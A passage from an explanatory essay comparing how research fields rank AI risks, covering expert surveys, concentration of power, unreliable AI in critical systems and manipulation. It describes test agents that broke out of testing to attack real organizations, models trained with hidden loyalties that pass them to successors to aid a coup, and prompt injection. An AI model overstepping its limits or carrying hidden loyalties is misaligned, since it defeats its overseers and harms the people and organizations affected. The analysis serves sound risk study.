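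The second explanation seems at least as likely. The study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence, loss of autonomy and weaker social ties, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale covers these directly. One expert chose overreliance as a top concern because it "evolves silently" and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. Another gave the example of lawyers submitting court documents that cite invented cases, which could easily cost $10,000 each time. This harm is common and well documented, but a single incident only just reaches "minor" on the scale.

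An expert who is certain that overreliance will do substantial harm, and no worse, gives it a score of 3. That is well below the top score of 3.49, which experts can reach by assigning some of their points to the severe and catastrophic levels. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* also says that the catastrophe threshold pushes respondents beyond familiar concerns such as bias and made-up answers.

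The UCL survey may understate concern about overreliance because it splits theответs into narrow categories. "Overuse" (3.3%) and "uncritical use" (3.0%) could together reach 6.3% and rank fifth, just behind jobs. Neither survey shows whether concern about overreliance varies much between fields.

### Objections to the catastrophe estimates

Some of the strongest criticism of the Delphi study's catastrophe estimates came from its own panel. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. Vasco Grilo made a similar point in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), an online announcement of the study.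 He wondered whether the probabilities would change much if the question covered every source of risk. If not, he suggested, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that already existed.

Experts also seem to have interpreted the financial threshold in different ways. In their comments, some put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion by the five years, and argued that scams and cyberattacks had already passed it. Others may have pictured a single disaster. The difference is large because the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI recorded for 2025, with or without AI, would total more than $100 billion if they continued for five years. The panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may therefore combine fears of a future disaster with the view that the catastrophe has already begun.

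Saeri and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that experts may have imagined different kinds of harm, and that the severity levels may not be equivalent across them. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They call 10% a reference point for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below it. They defend their panel by arguing that general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 risks apart. They also say that the estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but this is a loose standard, since estimates of 20% and 2% would meet it.

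Their public conclusions are bolder. In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, co-author Neil Thompson said that risks of this size would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation, and called the findings "a call to arms". That comparison requires probabilities that match how often disasters happen, but Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarize belief. Although the estimates are good evidence that many specialists are very worried, they are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

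### What a proper test would need

Neither the Delphi paper nor its supplement contains a ranking by field. Saeri and colleagues say that their data are public on the Open Science Framework, a research repository. If the files link each person's answers to the expertise they declared, someone could compare the answers of experts on discrimination with those of experts on misaligned goals, leaving out anyone who declared both. The comparison would be rough, since many people would have declared both or neither.

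A proper test would sort people into fields before asking about risk, using their publications or their own description of their work, with a separate group for those who work in two fields. It would draw a random sample from each field and report how many people declined. Everyone would answer an open question and then rate the same risks, with cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons listed separately. The test would compare the answers experts gave before they saw one another's views, because later revisions can make fields look closer than they were at the start.

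The study would also need enough people from each field. If 25 economists answered and a quarter of them chose unemployment, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points. With 100 economists it would be about 8.5 points, so a study of four fields would need about 400 people, many more than the Delphi panel. The results should include each field's own ranking, the worst rank each risk received, and Kendall's W for the whole list.

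Until someone runs such a survey, whether a risk recurs across surveys with different weaknesses is better evidence than its exact rank in any one of them. Cyberattack, in some form, ranks near the top of all of them. But no survey reports separate results for ethics researchers or economists, so evidence about their priorities has to come mainly from what they publish.

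## Why do so many fields worry about concentration of power?

Researchers in all four fields have published warnings that AI could concentrate power, but they mean different things by it. Economists mostly mean a market with too few sellers, while ethics researchers mostly mean a handful of companies that everyone else depends on. Some safety researchers fear that a small group could take over a country. Security researchers worry about governments that can watch all their citizens at once.

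### High fixed costs and few firms

A developer spends a great deal on training a model before anyone uses it, and relatively little on each answer the model produces. Economists call the cost of training a fixed cost, because it stays the same however many customers there are, and they call the cost of serving each customer a variable cost. If F is the fixed cost, c the variable cost per unit and q the number of units sold, the average cost per unit is F/q + c.

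Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per unit to serve. A firm that sells a billion units spends $2 per unit, $1 on training and $1 on service. A firm that sells 100 million units spends $11 per unit, $10 on training and $1 on service. The larger firm can charge $5, earn $3 per unit and still undercut its rival's break-even price by $6, even if the rival's model is just as good.

The same arithmetic limits how many firms can survive. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, and customers together pay $5 billion more than it costs to serve them. That covers the training of five models. If the training cost triples while the $5 billion only doubles, it covers three. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing power for the most advanced systems roughly tripled every year over about 15 years. They think this increasingly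 pushes the market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. But the market for AI is also growing, and they think it is unclear whether it will grow faster than this spending.

Korinek and Vipra compare AI developers to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which competed at a loss for years until one or two survivors could raise prices. Some of the forces behind that outcome are weaker in AI. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, but a ChatGPT user gains little from other users, apart from the training data they generate. Another force may be stronger in AI, because if a laboratory's best model helps its programmers build the next one, the leader can pull further ahead with each generation, as long as progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

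The evidence of concentration among models themselves is mixed. At the end of 2023, products from OpenAI and from Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI's models, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google's accounted for 7%. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and people comparing answers preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. Third-ranked xAI was less than two years old. Many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their variable costs. Korinek and Vipra concluded there would be little reason to worry if competition stayed that fierce.

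Concentration is much clearer in hardware. In early 2024, one estimate put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which developers use to train and run models, at 98%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Some of the companies they rent from also sell competing models.

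A large market share doesn't prove that a firm can exploit its customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can also rise because efficient firms win business from inefficient ones. Better evidence of market power would be a cloud company raising its prices, or refusing to serve a rival laboratory, without losing much business. OpenAI has some protection against this because it has several suppliers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller CoreWeave as the main ones.

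### Control of data, infrastructure and public debate

Ethics researchers tend to worry less about prices than about companies' wider influence. The AI Now Institute studies and criticizes the AI industry, and its report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that large technology companies shape what researchers study, how public services work and what politicians believe about AI.

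Cloud computing shows how this dependence grows. Suppose a government hires the consultancy Deloitte to rebuild its benefits system. Deloitte has a partnership with Google's cloud business, so it can add Google's Gemini model more easily than a competitor's. The government may never have chosen Google. Brennan and colleagues write that AI is mostly used "on us, not by us", and this describes the position of a claimant whom the software wrongly rejects. The claimant has no contract with any of these companies and would not benefit from a lower price for Gemini.

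Control of research is concentrated in a similar way. Large companies own most of the computers and data that the biggest models require, they employ many of the leading researchers, and their laboratories are prominent at the main conferences. Brennan and colleagues think this helps explain why the field came to treat larger models as better. They accept that larger models did perform better from about 2012, which could also explain the change. Both explanations may be right, because companies had good reason to invest in a method that worked and that few others could afford.

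They also give examples of political influence. Google opened its recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan with the promise of better health care, then asked the federal government to override state AI laws. In Virginia, lawmakers proposed several bills in January 2025 to protect residents from the effects of data centres, such as higher electricity bills. A political committee connected to the industry's lobbying group gave more than $100,000 to state lawmakers. All but one of the bills failed, and the governor vetoed the other. These events suggest that the money decided the votes but don't prove it, since legislators may also have wanted the investment.

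Brennan and colleagues' evidence is strongest on how particular institutions came to depend on particular suppliers. It supports their general claim that AI consistently makes ordinary people's lives worse less well, because they selected the cases to document harm. An unusual strength of their argument about power is that it doesn't require AI to work well. Even if a benefits agency relies on bad software, the agency still has power over claimants and the supplier still has power over the agency.

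### How AI could help a small group seize a country

Some safety researchers make an argument that does depend on AI working well. Anyone who seizes power by force needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings and arrest opponents, and officials have to keep collecting taxes and paying salaries. Any of them can refuse. A coup attempt by hardliners in the Soviet government in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI could remove the need for this cooperation by doing the work of the soldiers and officials.

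Concentration of power could begin with ordinary decisions to save money. An army might replace drone pilots, supply officers and intelligence analysts with AI systems, and ministries might replace much of their staff. Each replacement could make sense by itself, but it would also remove a person who might have disobeyed an illegal order.

What happens next depends on whom the systems obey. If their designers make them loyal to a president or a general, rather than to the law, that person could order them to arrest the opposition. Someone at the developer could also train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to help that person. An army could then buy the model without knowing about it. If developers use the model to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

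A small group could also gain an advantage simply by having much better AI than anyone else. It might use thousands of copies to plan the takeover, break into military networks and find out which commanders would resist. Once in power, it would have less to fear from a general strike, because AI could keep the power stations and ministries running. (Workers might by then have lost much of their influence in any case, if employers no longer needed them.)

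Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and the argument requires several things to go wrong together. AI must become good enough to replace soldiers and officials, governments must give it that much authority, and they must miss or ignore the problem when they test it. Armies could also make a coup harder by buying from several suppliers and keeping people in command of weapons, but these precautions would be less useful against a head of state who already controls purchasing and can order officials to skip the tests. Davidson and colleagues' case is best read as a reason to set rules before armies start relying on such systems, since it provides little basis for estimating how likely a coup is.

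Korinek and Vipra reach a related conclusion from economics. They expect that if a few firms controlled AI able to do any mental work, their market power would turn into social and political power. Both arguments involve the possibility that a laboratory with a better internal model improves faster than its rivals. An economist would expect that laboratory to become a monopolist, while Davidson and colleagues focus on its having capabilities that nobody outside can match.

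### Surveillance and repression

A government can concentrate power without a coup, and AI can already help it watch people. Suppose a police state records a million ten-minute phone calls a day. Listening to them all would take nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At 150 words a minute, each call is roughly 2,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Korinek and Vipra give a price of $1 per 100,000 tokens for an OpenAI model in late 2024. At that price, producing that much text would cost two cents a call, or $20,000 a day. Sorting the transcripts would cost extra, but the total would still be far less than 21,000 salaries.

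Cheap surveillance also produces mistakes. If 100 of those million calls discuss a protest and the software wrongly flags 1% of the others, the police receive about 10,000 false alarms. This might make the system useless to a democratic police force. A repressive government may mind much less, because people who can't tell what will get them arrested become careful about everything they say.

Surveillance also worries ethics researchers. Brennan and colleagues describe police forces buying tools from companies such as Clearview AI and Palantir, and the use of AI in American immigration enforcement. They say immigration officials routinely violated legal norms even before AI was involved. The software made an existing power easier to use. Security researchers usually ask what a hostile or authoritarian state could do with such tools, whereas ethics researchers are at least as interested in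 democracies, where the people under surveillance have courts and elections but often little chance of using them effectively.

### One hazard or several?

The four accounts have different villains, and a survey that asks about "power centralization" cannot separate them.

| Field | Who gains power | How they gain it | Does it need far more capable AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Leading developers and owners of computing power | High fixed costs keep out smaller rivals | No |
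| AI ethics | Large technology companies and the institutions that buy from them | Others come to depend on their infrastructure and accept their account of AI | No |
| AI safety | A political leader, general or company executive | AI does work that soldiers and officials could refuse to do | Yes |
| Security research | Governments | AI makes it cheap to monitor and punish opponents | No, although better AI would extend it |

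If these are the same hazard, removing one should remove the others. Suppose a court broke up a dominant developer into five equal companies. Prices would probably fall, which would satisfy many economists. The benefits claimant would still have nobody to appeal to, and a government could buy surveillance software more cheaply than before. A coup might become harder because no company would have a unique model, but somebody could plant a hidden loyalty at any of five companies instead of one.

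The fields therefore share a concern about concentration of power but only partly agree on what the problem is. The hazards are separate, but one can make another worse. If a country's ministries and armed forces all rely on one or two suppliers, a leader who wants to misuse the suppliers' systems has only a few executives to persuade or threaten. This link is probably the best reason for the fields to work together, and it makes concentration in cloud computing important even to people who don't care about chatbot prices.

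### Could competition and falling prices disperse power?

Many of these worries would fade if AI became cheap and widely available. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), technological innovation can help new firms enter a market, but it can also strengthen the dominant ones. A two-person company using AI for code, contracts and advertising may be able to compete with a company of 50. Economists have also questioned whether data will keep the leading firms ahead. Korinek and Vipra cite work by Joshua Gans, who found that firms that are behind can catch up if each extra batch of data improves a model less than the previous batch did.

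The best-known example of this view came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, points out that shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose the same day. Investors apparently expected cheaper models to help companies that already had customers. Google, for example, can put its model in front of everyone who uses its search engine, an advantage that a small competitor with an equally good model lacks.

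The institute also argues that people use more AI when it gets cheaper, so total demand for computing grows. That may happen, but if the cost of an answer falls by 90%, total spending rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. Companies were still investing for growth some months after DeepSeek's release, when Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend about $300 billion on data centres and AI infrastructure that year.

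Later figures partly support both sides. The five largest owners' share of computing power rose during 2024 and 2025, so DeepSeek's efficiency didn't spread out ownership of the hardware. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading laboratories together probably used less than half. No single laboratory was close to controlling it, although Epoch expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity to keep growing faster than the world's in 2026. So far, competition has spread access to models much more than ownership of the machines they run on.

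Even perfect competition would leave some of the hazards in place, because low prices for AI benefit a secret police force as much as they benefit a shopkeeper who wants help with her accounts.

### Spreading control or restricting access

The fields disagree most about remedies. Antitrust law, public computing facilities and open model weights are all meant to spread control of AI more widely. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who downloads them can run or alter the model without the developer's permission. Licensing and restricted access would instead let only approved companies build or offer the most dangerous systems, which might leave those systems with the few firms that already have them.

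Supporters of open weights argue that people shouldn't need a company's permission to use a technology they depend on. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and researchers can examine it for bias. If the developer raises its prices or closes, users keep their copies. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so Korinek and Vipra consider zero the ideal price from the consumer's point of view. They think Meta gave away its Llama models partly because the first version was too weak to compete commercially with the leading models.

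Supporters of restriction reply that nobody can recall a downloaded model. Suppose a model could guide users through making a dangerous virus, and one user in a million wanted to make one. If ten million people downloaded the model, about ten would want to misuse it and could remove its safeguards in private. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can at least watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Korinek and Vipra are concerned about monopoly, but they accept that open release would no longer be feasible for models that pose severe risks, and that society might then have to sacrifice some competition for safety.

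This argument is strong for a model with a demonstrated ability to help cause mass deaths, but much weaker for ordinary models. Critics of licensing can also point out that its costs favour large firms. In the earlier example, a licence that costs $100 million adds ten cents per unit for the firm that sells a billion units and a dollar per unit for the firm that sells 100 million. Korinek and Vipra have a similar concern about the paperwork that the EU's AI Act requires from start-ups.

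Restricting access to powerful AI is a particular problem for safety researchers who worry about coups, because exclusive access is one of the dangers they describe. Davidson and colleagues propose giving several independent parties access to advanced capabilities and having outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. Many more people than a company's executives would then have access, but far fewer than everyone with an internet connection. The proposal would work only if those parties were truly independent, and a president who appoints all of them could defeat it.

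Open weights may also disperse less power than their supporters hope. A person can run a small model on a laptop, but the largest models need expensive chips, which users may have to rent from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. They can still switch to another cloud company. That would be an improvement for the benefits agency tied to Google, although the claimant might not notice a difference.

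Public computing facilities raise the question of who owns the machines. Korinek and Vipra favour more public funding for university research, citing figures that show the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. Brennan and colleagues are wary of subsidies for "public-interest AI", because technology companies clearly benefit and the public may not. If a government gives researchers vouchers for commercial clouds, the money goes to the companies whose power it was supposed to reduce. A state-owned data centre avoids some of this problem, but people who fear surveillance may not want the state to own one.

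Antitrust can conflict with safety too. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could stop a leading laboratory from extending its lead by making it share its research and give outsiders early access to its best tools. If those tools were dangerous, this would spread the danger along with the benefits. More competitors could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests. But other antitrust measures, such as blocking a merger or forbidding a cloud company from demanding exclusivity, don't spread dangerous knowledge. Regulators could also examine deals like the one in March 2024 in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence, without formally buying the company.

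Korinek and Vipra also consider treating AI developers like electricity companies. A developer could keep its weights secret but would have to serve similar customers on similar terms, so it couldn't favour its own products or cut off a competitor. This would address many economists' concerns and still allow the restrictions that safety researchers want. It would do less to satisfy Brennan and colleagues, who want to reject the industry's pursuit of large-scale AI altogether. It also wouldn't limit what the developer, or a government that took it over, could do with more powerful unreleased models.

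## Why is unreliable AI in critical systems a shared concern?

A critical system is one whose failure can kill people, cut off an essential service or leave someone without an income. Examples include power grids, hospitals, payment networks and aircraft controls. Ethics researchers also include the software that decides who receives public benefits, since losing home care by mistake can be as dangerous as losing electricity. Forecasters named errors in critical infrastructure among the most likely causes of an AI disaster. People who aren't experts worry about unreliable AI too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a global Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, who mentioned unreliability more often than any other concern about AI.

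AI can fail in a critical system for several reasons, and research fields stress different ones. Ethics researchers tend to focus on products that never worked as their sellers claimed, safety researchers on situations unlike those in the training data, and security researchers on attacks. AI can also fail because people rely on it too much, a concern that isn't specific to any one field. Economists are mainly interested in what happens when many systems fail at once.

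### Products that don't work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many AI products on sale do not work, though much of the debate about AI's dangers assumes that they do. From a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, they picked out 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology had failed, and sorted them by cause. Some products were meant to do something impossible, such as telling from a photograph whether a person is a criminal. Others might have worked, but their developers built or tested them badly, or the sellers exaggerated what they could do.

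One case comes from British immigration control. In 2014 the BBC reported that some international students had sent other people to take their English tests. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the tests, then used voice recognition to look for impostors. According to the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable", so it cleared only about 3%. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, started cancelling visas even though it did not have the expertise to check these results and had not yet asked an outside expert how good the voice evidence was.

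Experts later disagreed about the method's error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 34,000 invalid results, ETS wrongly rejected between 340 and 10,000 tests. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only a fraction of them won by disproving the accusation. Raji and colleagues see this as a design failure, because the people responsible put far more effort into catching cheats than into protecting honest students. If the higher estimates are right, the software was far too inaccurate to decide who should lose a visa, though it may have been accurate enough to pick out recordings for a person to review.

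The 283 cases show how AI products fail but not how often, since journalists rarely report on software that works.

### Unfamiliar situations

Safety researchers are more concerned with systems that pass their tests and then face unfamiliar conditions. Amodei, Olah and colleagues called this problem distributional shift in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Speech recognition trained on clear recordings, for example, does badly with background noise, yet it often reports high confidence in its mistakes. In another of their examples, an AI that runs a power grid wrongly calculates that a region is short of electricity, sends more power and overloads the grid. Engineers have no reason to step in because the system reports high confidence.

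Statisticians can sometimes predict how well a model will perform when the mix of cases changes. Let p₀(x) be the share of cases of type x in the training data, and p*(x) their share where the model is used. Weighting each training case by p*(x)/p₀(x) makes the training data resemble the new cases. Suppose a diagnostic model misdiagnoses 20% of patients over 80 and 5% of younger ones. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 10% of patients are over 80, so the overall error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%. At a second hospital, 40% are over 80. The older patients get a weight of 4 and the younger ones about 0.67, and the expected error rate rises to 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%.

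Data from one hospital can be used to estimate a diagnostic AI's error rate at a second hospital only if the same symptoms mean the same thing at both. If the second hospital has a different type of scanner, the true error rate could be 30%, and nobody would know until doctors had checked enough of the diagnoses. Amodei and colleagues warned that this assumption can't be tested, so relying on it could lead to silent failures.

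Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Raji and colleagues describe an outside evaluation that found the model's risk estimates did not generalize well to other hospitals and that it discriminated against under-represented groups. This failure could concern safety researchers because a group that rarely appears in the training data is an unfamiliar input, and ethics researchers because the group's members are often people whom hospitals already serve badly.

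### Relying on AI too much

Even a fairly reliable system can become dangerous if the people supervising it stop paying attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. The car did not detect the truck, so it did not brake or sound a warning. The driver could have taken over but did nothing. Federal investigators listed overreliance on automation among the causes and found that monitoring his use of the steering wheel was not an effective way to keep him engaged. Two years later, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved, but they rarely did.

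People tend to check a system less carefully as it improves, which can cancel much of the improvement. Suppose software makes an error in one case out of 100, and the person checking it catches 90% of the errors. Ten cases in 10,000 then go wrong. A new version makes an error in only one case out of 1,000, but the checker has become so used to correct answers that she catches just 10% of the errors. Nine cases in 10,000 still go wrong.

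People who check a computer's decisions may also feel unable to disagree with it. In 2011 Idaho began building a formula to set how much support people with developmental and intellectual disabilities would get from Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. When some people's support fell sharply, the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the formula worked and learned that it was a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose it. Raji and colleagues recount that the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of data entry errors and nonsensical figures, and built the formula on the rest. Officials who handled appeals could have caught the resulting mistakes, but they thought they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the formula.

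Crash investigations and court cases are good evidence that overreliance does serious harm. But they leave out trips where automation prevented a crash, so they can't show whether drivers would be safer without it. Overreliance ranked only 20th by severity in the Delphi study, but it makes the other kinds of failure harder to catch.

### Attacks

An AI system's average error rate is a poor measure of its security, because accidental failures are more or less random, while an attacker looks for an input that causes a failure and reuses it. If a hospital's AI assistant mishandles one message in a million, ordinary patients might trigger the fault once a year, but someone who discovers the right message can trigger it every time.

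In prompt injection, a common attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI system that processes the text follows them as if they came from its user. Security researchers therefore want to know what a system can access as well as how often it makes mistakes. An assistant that can only summarize emails does little harm when an attacker fools it, but one that can also change prescriptions might kill somebody. Critics cited by Raji and colleagues complain that some researchers who study attacks give too little thought to what real adversaries are likely to do.

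### Errors over many steps

Reliability has become more pressing with AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks of many steps, because small error rates add up over those steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Over 100 steps, the chance is about 37%. To complete 20 steps 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, making about one-twentieth as many errors. These figures understate the success rate of agents that can correct themselves. An agent that notices and repairs half its errors has an effective success rate of 99.5% per step, and would complete 20 steps about 90% of the time.

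Rabanser and colleagues studied whether agents are becoming more reliable as well as more capable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made some tools fail, to see how well the agents coped.

The consistency measure is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time, because the measure is meant to be independent of ability. An agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores only 0.36.

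Over two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Agents often failed at tasks that they had completed on another attempt, and many had trouble when a task was simply reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways of solving a problem. However, the newest models broke rules less often, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate.

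An agent's confidence estimates can become more accurate on average without helping a supervisor find its mistakes. If an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks and reports 90% confidence on every one, its confidence matches its success rate, but the supervisor can't use it to decide which tasks to check. On the general tasks, recent models were little better than earlier ones at assigning lower confidence to their failures than to their successes, and some were worse.

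Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, neither of which resembles running a power station, and newer models may do better. Reliability may also eventually follow from ability, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but their results suggest that reliability has so far improved slowly as ability has grown.

### When agents under test entered real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that test agents had attacked real organizations. The agents were both capable and unreliable. A safety researcher would ask why they did something their testers never intended. The event fits Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident, in which a system designed for one task produces harmful and unexpected results. The agents' objective may have rewarded success without ruling out harmful ways of achieving it. If so, the remedy is to change the objective or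 the training. A security researcher would call the same event a breach and ask how the agents got out, what they had access to, and which weaknesses in the organizations' systems let them in. She would care little that the intruder was a program, and would want better isolation of tests and closer monitoring.

Each remedy leaves some risk. Isolating tests doesn't help once a company gives the same model access to its customers' computers, and training a model to respect limits may not stop a criminal who steals it and removes the training.

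The incidents also weaken one of Raji and colleagues' arguments. In 2022 they called the fear of losing control of AI extremely premature, partly because a system has to work at all before it can work too well. The agents of 2026 were capable enough to get into real systems that they were too unreliable to stay out of. This is far from a permanent loss of control, but it shows that a system can be dangerously capable and badly unreliable at the same time.

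### Failing together

Engineers often protect critical systems with backups. If three backups each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If all three rely on the same AI model, whatever makes one fail will probably make the others fail too, and the chance of all three failing together is close to one in 100. Even if only one failure in ten has a cause common to all three, they fail together about one time in 1,000, a thousand times as often as independent backups would.

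AI models bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. A hospital that uses three suppliers could therefore have much less protection than its managers expect.

Shared algorithms can do harm even when nothing breaks down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each of them alone. A simplified example gives part of the reason. Suppose two employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, independently of each other, so that 1% of good applicants get no offer.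 If both switch to a shared algorithm that wrongly rejects only 5%, each makes half as many mistakes, but 5% of good applicants now get no offer from either. A shared algorithm can also help applicants find out where they have a realistic chance, though it makes results more variable for people at high risk, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

Financial regulators worry about a similar effect in markets. If hundreds of funds used trading agents built on one model, bad news could lead all the agents to sell. With few buyers left, prices would fall further than the news justified, which might set off more selling. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents responding alike "could amplify volatility in stress". The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* also reports her view that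 investors still use AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, so she was describing a future danger. The Bank is studying the problem with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. They are considering circuit breakers, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a crash.

Banks can also fail together because they share an AI supplier. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, has examined banks' reliance on a few AI providers. It considers how essential each service is, how few companies offer it and how easily a bank could replace it. Unreliable AI and the concentration of power become the same problem here, because a dominant supplier's mistake reaches all its customers.

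### Improve it, restrict it or leave it out

Official guidance on industrial AI combines ideas from several fields. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote it with eight other agencies, including the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain and Canada. They advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. They also warn that models can become less accurate when a production process changes, staff may forget how to run equipment by hand, and attackers may get around safety measures.

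The agencies' voluntary guidance is strictest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because they sometimes invent facts. Other machine learning can still be useful, for example to predict when a generator will need repairs. The agencies prefer that plants send data out to such a model without giving it permanent access to their networks, and that they keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

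They also want to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved. That may be practical at a dam, where an engineer has time to approve a change. Trading agents act much faster, and Breeden has said that relying on a person to oversee every agent's actions is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Rabanser and colleagues would require agents to be more reliable as they become more autonomous. They think an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Their rule depends on the human reviewer staying alert, and the Tesla and Uber crashes are reason to doubt that reviewers will.

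Safety researchers mostly want to improve systems, for example by training models on more varied data or getting them to ask for help when they are uncertain. Ethics researchers more often ask whether anyone should use the system at all. Raji and colleagues argue that a product that doesn't work shouldn't be on the market, so there is no need to weigh its harms and benefits. This is convincing for software that claims to recognize criminals by their faces, since no amount of training data will make it work, but less convincing for a benefits formula that gets 5% of cases wrong if the overworked officials it replaces got 8% wrong. An ethics researcher could reply that the officials' mistakes were scattered, while the formula makes the same mistake about everyone in the same position and may be harder to appeal against.

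Similar technology can work better in one use than in another. Raji and Dobbe describe how the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend cancer treatments. The system relied on guidelines and journal articles because privacy law prevented it from using patient records, and it adapted poorly when a new drug changed how doctors treated lung cancer. When the project ended, no doctor had trusted the system enough to use it on patients. IBM had more success with a Watson product for genetic data, which are structured and consistently recorded.

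## How serious is AI-enabled manipulation, and do the fields mean the same thing by it?

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Unlike an unreliable system, which does harm by failing, a manipulative system may do harm while working exactly as its operator wants. Survey questions are mostly about false information, which only partly overlaps with manipulation.

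A bank's chatbot can show the difference between error, disinformation, persuasion and manipulation. If it mistakenly tells a customer that a savings account pays 5% interest when it pays 3%, the output is false but nobody meant to deceive her. If a fraudster builds a copy of the chatbot to deliberately spread a false story that the bank is about to fail, that is disinformation. If the chatbot shows her that paying off a credit card at 20% interest would save more than the account could earn, it persuades her with an argument she can check. If it offers her life insurance just after she mentions her father's death, because grieving customers rarely compare prices, it manipulates her, even if everything it tells her is true.

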